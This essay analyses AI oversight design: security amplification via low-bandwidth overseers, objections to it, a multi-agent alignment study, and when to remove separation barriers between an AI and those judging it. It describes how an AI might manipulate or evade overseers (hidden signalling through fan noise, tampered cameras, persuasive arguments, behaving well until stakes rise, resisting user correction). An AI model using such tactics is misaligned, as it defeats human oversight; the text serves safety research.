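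The group might read a sentence this way by having one member learn only that it has received a list of words, while others each look at a single word and answer questions about it. If some three-word phrase made every copy fail, the group could work out what a sentence containing it meant without any member reading the whole phrase. A member might still come up with the phrase by accident, so Christiano would have members vary their behaviour at random to make it harder for an attacker to steer them towards it.

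He measures complexity by imagining a well-meaning person who picks questions at random, using many different methods. Half the time, the person picks a random question and then picks one of the subquestions that come up in answering it. If μ(Q) is the probability of ending up with question Q, its complexity is

k(Q) = −log μ(Q).

Complexity is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2, so a question with a 1 in 1,024 chance of being picked has a complexity of 10 bits.

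To compare a subquestion Q′ with the original question Q, suppose that every question has N subquestions and that Q₁, Q₂ and so on are all the questions that lead to Q′. The person uses the subquestion method half the time, picks Qᵢ with probability μ(Qᵢ), and then picks Q′ with probability 1/N. Adding these up gives

μ(Q′) ≥ (μ(Q₁) + μ(Q₂) + …) / 2N.

Q′ is therefore simpler than Q if Q accounts for less than 1/(2N) of the total in brackets, which means that someone who saw only Q′ would have less than a 1/(2N) chance of guessing that it came from Q. With 16 subquestions, that limit is 1/32, or 2⁻⁵, so each subquestion must leave out about 5 bits of information about the original.

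Asking when an event happened passes easily because many different questions could lead to it, such as whether the event caused the Great Depression or whether it resulted from the Spanish flu. If 64 equally likely questions lead to the same subquestion, the subquestion is at least twice as likely as any one of them, and so at least one bit simpler. If only 16 do, the formula does not guarantee that the subquestion is simpler.

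Christiano would feel fairly safe if a careful overseer faced only 10⁸ possible inputs and quite unsafe at 10³⁰, but he doesn't know where between them attacks would appear. Saunders calculated that, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, these numbers correspond to phrases of two words and about seven. Christiano thinks testers could check the lower figure. He estimates that ten people each writing a question every 30 seconds would produce about 2 million a year, and that deliberately searching for attacks would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling.

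In bits, the two figures are about 27 and 100. If each split removed only one bit, getting from 100 to 27 would take 73 rounds, and a full tree with 16 branches at every split would contain about 10⁸⁸ questions. Christiano's scheme avoids building this tree by training a new model on the group's answers after each round. But that training needs an overseer who has the information the model has about its own answers, so security amplification can't replace the informed oversight described earlier.

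The whole argument requires that:

- there is a workable way to break questions down;
- the measure of complexity tracks how hard attacks are to find;
- every question above k_0 splits into strictly simpler ones;
- every question below k_0 is safe;
- a group of cooperative members is itself cooperative;
- members who see only simple questions can still do the job together.

Christiano has not established these conditions, and he expects someone to find a better definition of complexity than his. He also describes a kind of argument that could defeat the scheme. It would convince its readers, still look convincing when they examined a summary of why it convinced them, and so on at every level. He found it hard to think of a plausible example, but the ten alignment papers that all relied on one mistaken theory are close to one, because members who each checked one paper would find nothing wrong.

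In 2018 he offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed. Eric Langlois, one of the winners announced in *Prize for probable problems*, challenged the assumption that a group is safe if each of its members is safe. Langlois argued that any group able to answer general questions can probably carry out any computation, so an attacker could write an input that works as a program. Each member would perform a harmless step, such as copying a symbol, while the group computed whatever the attacker wanted. Hackers do something similar when they chain together harmless fragments of a computer's existing software. Saunders added that members who see very little may be less able to notice such an input, so a design that protects each member could leave the whole system more exposed.

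### What small pieces leave out

Saunders, another prizewinner, distinguished two kinds of overseer that readers of Christiano's work tended to confuse. A *high-bandwidth* overseer is a person who spends between 15 minutes and a day on a task, reads as much of the material as time allows and delegates the rest. A *low-bandwidth* overseer handles only inputs from a small fixed set and passes everything else to other copies without looking at it. Because the set is finite, developers could in principle replace the person with a table of their answers to every possible input.

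The high-bandwidth design is easier to imagine working because it resembles an ordinary organisation, but one corrupted copy could corrupt the others. Christiano's argument for security applies to the low-bandwidth design. Saunders warned against crediting a single proposal with both the familiarity of the first design and the security of the second.

A low-bandwidth overseer loses any skill that depends on seeing the whole input. Good translators know more about French than they can put into rules, and they use that knowledge when they read whole sentences. If no member sees a whole sentence, the translation gets worse, and after enough rounds of splitting, the group may only be able to recommend a dictionary. Christiano accepts this loss and hopes the group could learn to use outside expertise safely.

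A group of overseers may keep some skills even when a task is split among its members. Christiano tried a game in which two debaters disagree about what a picture shows. One might say that it shows a cat because it has pointed ears, then that the ears are pointed because two lines meet at a certain angle, and so on until the debaters disagree about a single pixel, which the judge is allowed to look at. After three rounds, he thought the honest debater could win quite easily. A group could therefore classify an image without any member seeing it, at least when the claims about it reduce to pixels.

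Wei Dai, who won the largest share of the prize, argued that the ability to cooperate may be among the skills lost. Being helpful and leaving the user in control requires understanding what people mean and what they would object to, and much of that knowledge can't be put into rules either. An overseer that learned only from small pieces would take requests too literally. In Dai's example, a user asks an AI to make money and it hacks into the user's bank, not knowing that the user would think this wrong. Christiano replied that this would be a failure of competence, and that an AI that still accepted correction could recover from it.

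But Christiano gave an example in which harmless questions lead to a harmful answer. Suppose a group splits "What should I do for this user?" into "What does the user want?" and "What behaviour is best according to those values?" If the answer to the first is slightly wrong, the best way to satisfy the mistaken values may include stopping the user from correcting them. Nobody in the group has asked whether the user should stay in control. Christiano would have the group ask what it should do given its best guess about the user's values, which allows for the guess being wrong.

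Dai saw a dilemma in learning from outside experts too. If the group questions them using large pieces of material, it may corrupt them and then learn from their corrupted answers, but if it uses small pieces, it won't get the knowledge it needs. Dai concluded that there was no clear way to learn cooperation safely.

Low-bandwidth overseers also have a commercial problem. In a later online discussion, one researcher thought such an overseer was unlikely to be competitive with other ways of building AI, and preferred to filter out strange inputs. Another participant recalled that Christiano had been evenly divided between the two designs. Developers who find a restricted overseer too weak would be tempted to lift the restriction.

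### When nobody checks the whole

Dividing a task can weaken safety even when nobody is attacking the group. *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that teams of AI agents met business goals better than single agents but behaved less well by other standards. In *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues investigated why. They asked single Claude models and teams of nine copies of the same model to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose.

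In each team, a manager divided the work among eight programmers. The table shows how the teams compared with single agents on this task and on a second one, building a news recommender that avoids misinformation:

| Model | Change in share of sepsis cases caught | Change in share of recommended articles free of misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | −59 points | −3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −36 points | −12 to −17 points |
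| Claude Opus 4.6 | −35 points | −12 to −17 points |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | −5 points | −12 to −17 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1 point | −12 to −17 points |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, lost the most from teamwork on one task and the least on the other, so a model's ability predicted poorly how its teams would behave.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the teams' worse performance on the sepsis task to *diffusion of responsibility*. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, and those that noticed patients coming to harm were more likely to treat it as someone else's problem. Averaged across the models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more sepsis cases than teams. The difference shrank to 4 points once the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it. This explanation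 fitted the news recommender less well.

The researchers tried assigning a reviewer to each programmer, having programmers review one another, and having the manager review everything. None of these reliably brought the teams' choices back into line with a single agent's, even when the reviewers were instructed to consider the safety of the whole system. The most effective approach was to have the manager write a safety document for the team and put one agent in charge of the finished program's safety, with permission to change any part of it.

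These results are relevant to Christiano's assumption that cooperative members make a cooperative group. Every agent was cooperative and had no reason to deceive the others, yet the teams often made choices that a single copy of the same model would not have made. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson draws a similar conclusion from real cases, including one in which a swarm of OpenAI agents secretly coordinated to hack another company.

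The study shows a difficulty with the low-bandwidth design, because the most effective remedy included an agent that could examine the whole system and change any part of it. Such an agent would also be exposed to any attack, so a low-bandwidth group can't include one. If a high-bandwidth group includes one, an attacker needs to corrupt only that agent. The study does not show that a group of overseers is easier to manipulate, since the agents were mostly building things, no one was trying to mislead the reviewers, and all the models came from one developer.

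## Separation safeguards and when removing them is justified

Being able to inspect everything an AI does also exposes an overseer to all of it. Separation safeguards reduce that exposure but limit what the overseer can learn, so developers may want to remove them once the overseer can cope without them. In 2012, LessWrong users argued about when an overseer would reach that point while discussing a proposal for giving an AI its goals.

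### A goal defined by a hypothetical person

Nobody can yet write down what people value precisely enough for a powerful AI to pursue it safely. In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) tried to specify a goal without listing any values. His definition combines H, an exact mathematical description of one person's brain, with T, an idealised computer of unlimited power. The hypothetical person could use the computer to build a pleasant place to live, create colleagues, simulate whole worlds and think for as long as they liked. They would eventually output a number, and the AI's goal is to maximise it.

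An AI could reason about this program's output without anyone running it, much as a spectator can be confident, without predicting the moves, that a chess champion will beat a beginner. Christiano offered the definition as the first precise goal he knew of that would not obviously lead to terrible results, but he didn't think it was an adequate way to control AI.

Suppose the people in the program work out how the AI would behave, and output 1 if it would help humanity and 0 if it wouldn't. The AI can't send the program a message, but its behavior affects the number, so an AI that understands this has a reason to help. If the people ignored the AI, nothing it did would change the number, and it would have no reason to choose one action over another.

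### Whether to let the AI in

In *formalizing value extrapolation*, the LessWrong discussion of the proposal, one commenter pointed out that this dependence could also work in the AI's favour. The AI might use "acausal control" to make the hypothetical person output an easily achieved goal. The person would be responding to their own model of the AI, as with the threats that work without a message. On further thought, the commenter called this a pretty strong argument against the whole approach.

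A reply argued that the AI can't control a program that doesn't listen to it, and called this "a kind of reverse AI box problem", in which people inside the box must keep the AI out instead of keeping it in. The program should therefore take no input and output its result blindly. It should also not run the AI internally, but the reply argued that this added no further problem, since the people inside would have to avoid running any other hostile AI too.

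Christiano disagreed. "Once you are powerful enough you let the AGI [artificial general intelligence] in", he wrote, "because this is how you control it". He added that outputting a goal whose definition refers to the AI would be equivalent.

A further objection was that the AI is supposed to control the final number but shouldn't control the researchers who decide how to calculate it. Similarly, a student's work determines the mark it gets, but the student should have no influence over the marking scheme. On this view, the people in the program could let the AI in only after they had finished writing the scheme.

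Another participant suggested that Christiano saw this separation as "just a safety heuristic", which the simulated researchers might discard or modify once they became powerful enough. They might partly simulate the AI, or reason about how it would respond to different goals, once they understood enough theory to do so safely. This fits Christiano's own description of the design, in which he wanted the program to be free to do anything, including simulating the AI. The program could then control the AI's behaviour in detail, for example by encouraging the AI to replace itself with a different sort of agent. The simulated people could also watch the AI reasoning about them when they decided its reward.

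But a researcher with unlimited computing power could simulate the AI on the first day, long before understanding how to do so safely. Christiano's remark mentions only power. The case for removing the barrier is much stronger if the researcher also has this understanding, a condition that the sympathetic reading adds.

### A trade between two worlds

One commenter suggested viewing the proposal as an acausal trade, an exchange between parties who can't communicate but can reason about each other. The AI can affect the real world but cares only about a number in the hypothetical one, where people care about the real world but can't act in it. The AI could therefore make the real world good in return for a high number.

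For this to work, the AI's reward must depend on what it does. Suppose the people reward the AI with 1 if they think it is helping and 0 otherwise, and they judge this correctly with probability *a*. The AI's average reward is then *a* for helping and 1 − *a* for not helping. If *a* is 50%, it has no reason to help. If *a* is 90%, it gets 0.9 for helping and 0.1 for not helping. But if the AI could behave badly and still persuade the people to output 1 more than 90% of the time, it would get a higher reward by not helping. Letting the AI in could raise the people's accuracy but also give the AI the means to persuade them.

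The trade also assumes that the people in the hypothetical world want to benefit the real one. Another objection in the thread was that human values may be largely selfish, in which case the simulated people might have the AI serve them instead of the living people who built it.

### Christiano's later definition

Christiano proposed a different definition in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). It relies on people who live in the real world under an AI's protection and answer questions about how they want their own future to go. They can delegate harder judgements to people in later, similar situations.

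When discussing the change, Christiano said his basic concern was that an AI capable of gaining power might still be unable to reason about the original definition. In an example from the 2012 thread, the definition replaces the brain data with a cryptographic hash, a short code from which no real computer could recover the data. The unlimited computer T could still recover it by trying every possibility, so the definition would pick out the same person. People who knew this could say that the person would probably object to torture, but an AI with only the definition could not work that out.

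A lesser concern was that people with unlimited computing power would be so unlike real people that they might reach bad conclusions. Commenters had already suggested that such a person might become resentful, procrastinate forever in simulated pleasures, or change their values before finishing the job. Christiano himself had expected that discovering he was hypothetical would change his views about the moral importance of hypothetical people.

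Neither concern is about acausal control, so the new definition doesn't settle whether to let the AI in. Christiano still wanted some separation between the AI and the people judging it. He worried that people might favour any future they recognised as their own, and that correcting for this could mean giving up "the decoupling that lets us avoid incentives for manipulation".

### The case for removal and the case against

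Christiano's remark can be expanded into an argument with four premises:

1. To control an AI in detail, overseers need to know how it would respond to the goals and rules they are considering.
2. They can learn this only by observing the AI, talking to it or predicting it.
3. All of these are channels of influence, so a barrier that closes every channel also withholds the information.
4. A sufficiently capable overseer can use the information without losing its judgement.

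The third premise follows from the definition of a channel. If nothing about the AI can affect a verdict, the verdict will be the same for a safe AI and a dangerous one.

An overseer who knows nothing about a particular AI can partly get around the second premise by writing a rule that responds to it, such as releasing the AI only if it passes certain tests. As with the marking scheme, the AI's performance affects the outcome without changing the rule. However, the overseer has to anticipate the ways an AI could pass without being safe. In the art example, a blind overseer who had never thought of plagiarism would write a rule that rewarded copies.

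Most of the disagreement is about the fourth premise. *How Do We Align an AGI Without Getting Socially Engineered?* calls adding information channels one of the strongest ways to weaken a safeguard, because an AI can use them to manipulate the researchers and then get their help in defeating the other safeguards. It also warns of unintended channels, such as a cooling fan whose speed the AI changes to send Morse code. Cleverer overseers are more likely to notice the pattern in the fan noise and so receive the message.

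The argument against removing separation safeguards is that contact with the AI may open more channels for manipulation when the overseer is more capable, as in the earlier model. But a more capable overseer also benefits more from contact, so the balance depends on how quickly the channels and the benefits each grow with capability.

### Comparing the benefit with the risk

Let B be the benefit of removing a barrier, L the loss if the AI compromises the overseer's judgement, and Δp the amount by which removal raises the probability of that happening. Removal is worthwhile on average only if

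B > Δp × L.

If the benefit is 1 and the loss is 10,000, the added probability must be below 1 in 10,000. The next table applies the rule to three overseers, with made-up numbers and a loss of 10,000 in each case:

| Overseer | Benefit of removal | Channels opened | Chance that each succeeds | Expected loss | Remove? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 1 | 2 | 0.01% | 2 | No |
| Stronger | 4 | 10 | 0.005% | 5 | No |
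| Stronger and more resistant | 4 | 10 | 0.002% | 2 | Yes |

The stronger overseer gains four times as much from contact as the weaker one and is half as likely to fail on any given channel, but the barrier should stay. Removing it becomes worthwhile once the chance of manipulation succeeding on each channel falls below 0.004%. To be "powerful enough", an overseer would therefore need a certain level of resistance to manipulation, which it might not reach just by getting better at using what it learns.

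The rule can also favour removal at much higher levels of risk, because a barrier can itself cause disasters. Suppose that an overseer behind a barrier has a 2% chance of approving a dangerous AI out of ignorance, that contact with the AI would reduce this to 0.5%, and that such a mistake is as bad as being compromised. The benefit of removal is then 150 (1.5% of 10,000), so removal is worthwhile if it adds less than 1.5 percentage points to the probability of compromise. This is the best reply for those who favour removal, because anyone who treats the barrier as free of risk will set B far too low.

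### An overseer that certifies itself

If the overseer estimates these numbers, its estimates may already reflect the AI's influence, since a barrier against messages doesn't stop the overseer from predicting the AI's behavior or seeing the results of its work. An AI that benefits from contact has reason to use any early influence to make the overseer feel ready for more contact.

An overseer's declaration that it is ready can even be evidence that the AI has compromised it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the AI has already done so. A sound overseer, being careful, declares itself ready half the time, while a compromised one always does. Out of 100 overseers, 45 sound ones and 10 compromised ones would declare themselves ready, so the declaration raises the chance that an overseer is compromised from 10% to about 18%.

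Overconfidence causes the same problem without any influence from the AI, because the overseers that choose contact will tend to be those that underestimate its risk.

In the 2012 proposal, the hypothetical person and whoever they create decide when they are powerful enough. Nobody outside the program checks this decision, and the AI acts on the result. One commenter asked how to be sure that a reasonably intelligent person was intelligent enough for the scheme, given that a "village fool" would not be. Christiano addressed whether an AI would be intelligent enough to understand the process, but not whether the person would be good enough to carry it out.

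An outside reviewer could make the decision instead. It would be safer for the reviewer to set a pass mark before any contact and then look only at test results, not at the overseer's reasons for thinking it is ready. If the AI's arguments persuaded the overseer, they might also persuade the reviewer when the overseer repeated them. The reviewer need not be as capable as the overseer, because someone who plants an error in a proof knows the proof is wrong even if they could never have found the error. However, a less capable reviewer may not be able to plant subtle enough errors, and a more capable one raises the question of who certified the reviewer.

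With a benefit of 1 and a loss of 10,000, wrongly removing the barrier is far worse than wrongly keeping it. Developers could therefore require several reviewers to agree before anyone removes a barrier, but allow any one of them to restore it.

### How many trials the rule requires

If the probability of failure in each trial is p and the trials are independent, an overseer passes n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. To be 95% confident that p is below 1 in 10,000, a tester needs enough trials that an overseer at that limit would have only a 5% chance of passing them all. This takes

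n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999) ≈ 30,000.

At ten minutes each, 30,000 trials would take one person 5,000 hours, or about two and a half working years. Copies of an AI overseer could finish them in an afternoon. But several things can make even this number too small:

- **A failure.** If the overseer fails once, the tester needs about 47,000 trials in total to reach the same conclusion.
- **Missed failures.** If the tester notices only one failure in ten, a clean record requires about 300,000 trials.
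- **Repetition.** If the trials consist of 300 kinds of argument with 100 similar versions of each, and an overseer either falls for a kind or doesn't, there are really only 300 trials. They would show only that fewer than about 1% of such kinds succeed.
- **Failures behind the barrier.** If overseers already fail 1% of the time with the barrier in place, the tester has to compare two failure rates. Showing that removal adds less than 1 in 10,000 would take more than five million trials with the barrier and as many without it, even if the two rates turned out equal.

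The tester is especially likely to miss failures here because a manipulated overseer may not detect its own failure. The tester therefore needs cases with known answers, but the AI might influence the overseer in ways those cases don't cover.

Trials can also cause the harm they measure. An overseer with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would be compromised about three times in 30,000 trials. If each failure led to the full loss, the trials would cause a loss of 30,000 points to justify a benefit of 1. They are worthwhile only if failures in them do little damage, so no real decision can depend on the verdicts, and the overseers who take part must be unable to influence anyone afterwards. Developers can prevent that influence when the overseers are copies of an AI by deleting them, but human overseers would go home and could still influence other people.

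### Why a weaker AI may not be a fair test

Using a less capable AI in the trials can limit the damage. But an overseer that has resisted every argument a weaker AI can produce may never have seen the kind of argument that would defeat it. A good record can also become out of date quickly. Under the rating formula from the oversight games, an overseer that wins with odds of 10,000 to 1 will, with no change in its own ability, win with odds of only 1,000 to 1 against an AI whose rating in the game is 400 points higher. Its risk of failure is then ten times the limit.

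More trials against the weaker AI don't solve this. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the overseer's record in those trials doesn't carry over to the stronger AI, which would then succeed 1% of the time. The overall risk is at least 0.1%, ten times the limit, even if the overseer passes a billion trials. To satisfy the rule, the tester would need to be more than 99% sure that the record carries over, and that confidence has to come from understanding why the overseer resists influence.

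The stronger AI may also be better at recognising tests, in which case trials against it would be weak evidence too. This is less of a worry if the influence is a habit from training, such as a confident tone, because it should appear in tests as well as in real use.

Weaker AIs are still useful for ruling overseers out, because an overseer that a weak AI can mislead is very unlikely to be safe with a strong one. Testers can make the test harder by giving the weak AI advantages that a strong one wouldn't need, such as a thousand practice attempts against copies of the overseer, a full record of the overseer's past mistakes and weeks to prepare a single message. Even then, the weak AI may not produce arguments that depend on ideas it can't come up with.

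### Opening the barrier partly

Developers don't have to choose between no contact and full contact. They could open some channels and keep others closed:

| Arrangement | What the overseer learns | Main channel that remains |
|---|---|---|
| The overseer writes rules before any contact | Nothing about this AI | The AI's behaviour under the rules |
| The AI only answers questions | Answers to questions the overseer chose | Persuasion through the answers |
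| The overseer watches the AI reason but can't talk to it | How the AI reaches decisions | Reasoning shaped for an audience |
| One copy of the overseer has full contact and sends the others a short verdict | The verdict | A false verdict |
| Full contact | Anything the AI or its behaviour can reveal | All of them |

*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* considers AIs that can only answer questions. It calls them strictly safer than general AIs, but notes that people remain vulnerable to traps and social engineering, or may become dependent on the answers. Dependence is easy to miss because each answer can be harmless. An overseer who asks for help with every hard case may gradually lose the ability to judge one alone, and the barrier cannot protect independent judgement that the overseer no longer exercises.

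Watching without talking is close to what Christiano had in mind for the simulated people. It stops the AI from tailoring its replies to an overseer's questions, but an AI that expects to be watched can still choose what to think. Even under a complete ban on messages, the AI can still influence an overseer through its effects on the world. Christiano and colleagues begin with the example of an AI whose plans might tamper with cameras so that they show happy people whatever is really happening. An overseer who relies on the cameras could be misled without receiving any message from the AI.

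A group of AI overseers can easily limit its exposure to the AI it oversees by sending only one copy to meet it. If that copy can report only one of four verdicts, the report carries two bits, too little to pass on a persuasive argument. The verdict can still be wrong, so the other overseers have to treat it as one piece of evidence among several, which makes it less useful. Low-bandwidth oversight applies similar limits to every member of a group.

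A different approach is to leave a channel open and remove the AI's incentive to misuse it. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) studied AIs that learn their values from people and may therefore have an incentive to influence what they learn. Suppose an AI's expected score is 90 if people give it an easy goal and 10 if they give it a hard one. It would gain 80 by steering them towards the easy goal, which is the worry that began the 2012 exchange. Armstrong describes an "indifferent" agent that has no such incentive. Adding 80 to the score whenever people choose the hard goal would make this AI indifferent, because its expected score would be 90 either way.

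The compensating reward has to match the AI's own expectations. If the AI really expects to score 5 on the hard goal, it still gains 5 by steering people away from that goal. Indifference also doesn't prevent accidental influence, and an AI that doesn't care what its overseers decide has no reason to protect them from anyone else who tries to influence them.

### Opening it for a while

If developers can close the barrier again before a compromised overseer does serious harm, they can accept more risk. Let d be the probability that they notice in time and S the smaller loss if they do. The rule becomes

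B > Δp × [(1 − d)L + dS].

If the benefit is 1 and the loss is 10,000, but noticing the problem in time reduces the loss to 10, a 90% chance of noticing raises the acceptable added probability from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 1,000. Removing safeguards in stages also limits the loss, by starting with decisions where a mistake would do little harm. With the benefit still at 1, a loss of 100 allows an added probability of up to 1%, which takes about 300 clean trials to establish. A loss of 1,000 allows 0.1% and takes about 3,000. An AI that plans ahead could behave well through the early stages and wait for the decisions that matter, so a clean record in those stages is stronger evidence if the AI can't tell the stages apart.

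Restoring separation does not undo any influence an AI has already had. Someone who has talked to the AI for a month will remember the conversations after the developers disconnect it, and may argue for reconnecting it. Developers who plan to remove a separation safeguard temporarily therefore need to decide beforehand who can restore it, and should choose someone who has had no contact with the AI.

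AI overseers have an advantage here because developers can save a copy before contact and return to it afterwards. But the saved copy lacks whatever the overseer learned during contact. A summary of those lessons could expose the copy to the same manipulation, but without one, developers have risked contact for a single verdict. They can reduce the problem by passing on only what the saved copy can check for itself, such as a test that exposes a fault in the AI. They would have to withhold a claim that the AI is trustworthy.
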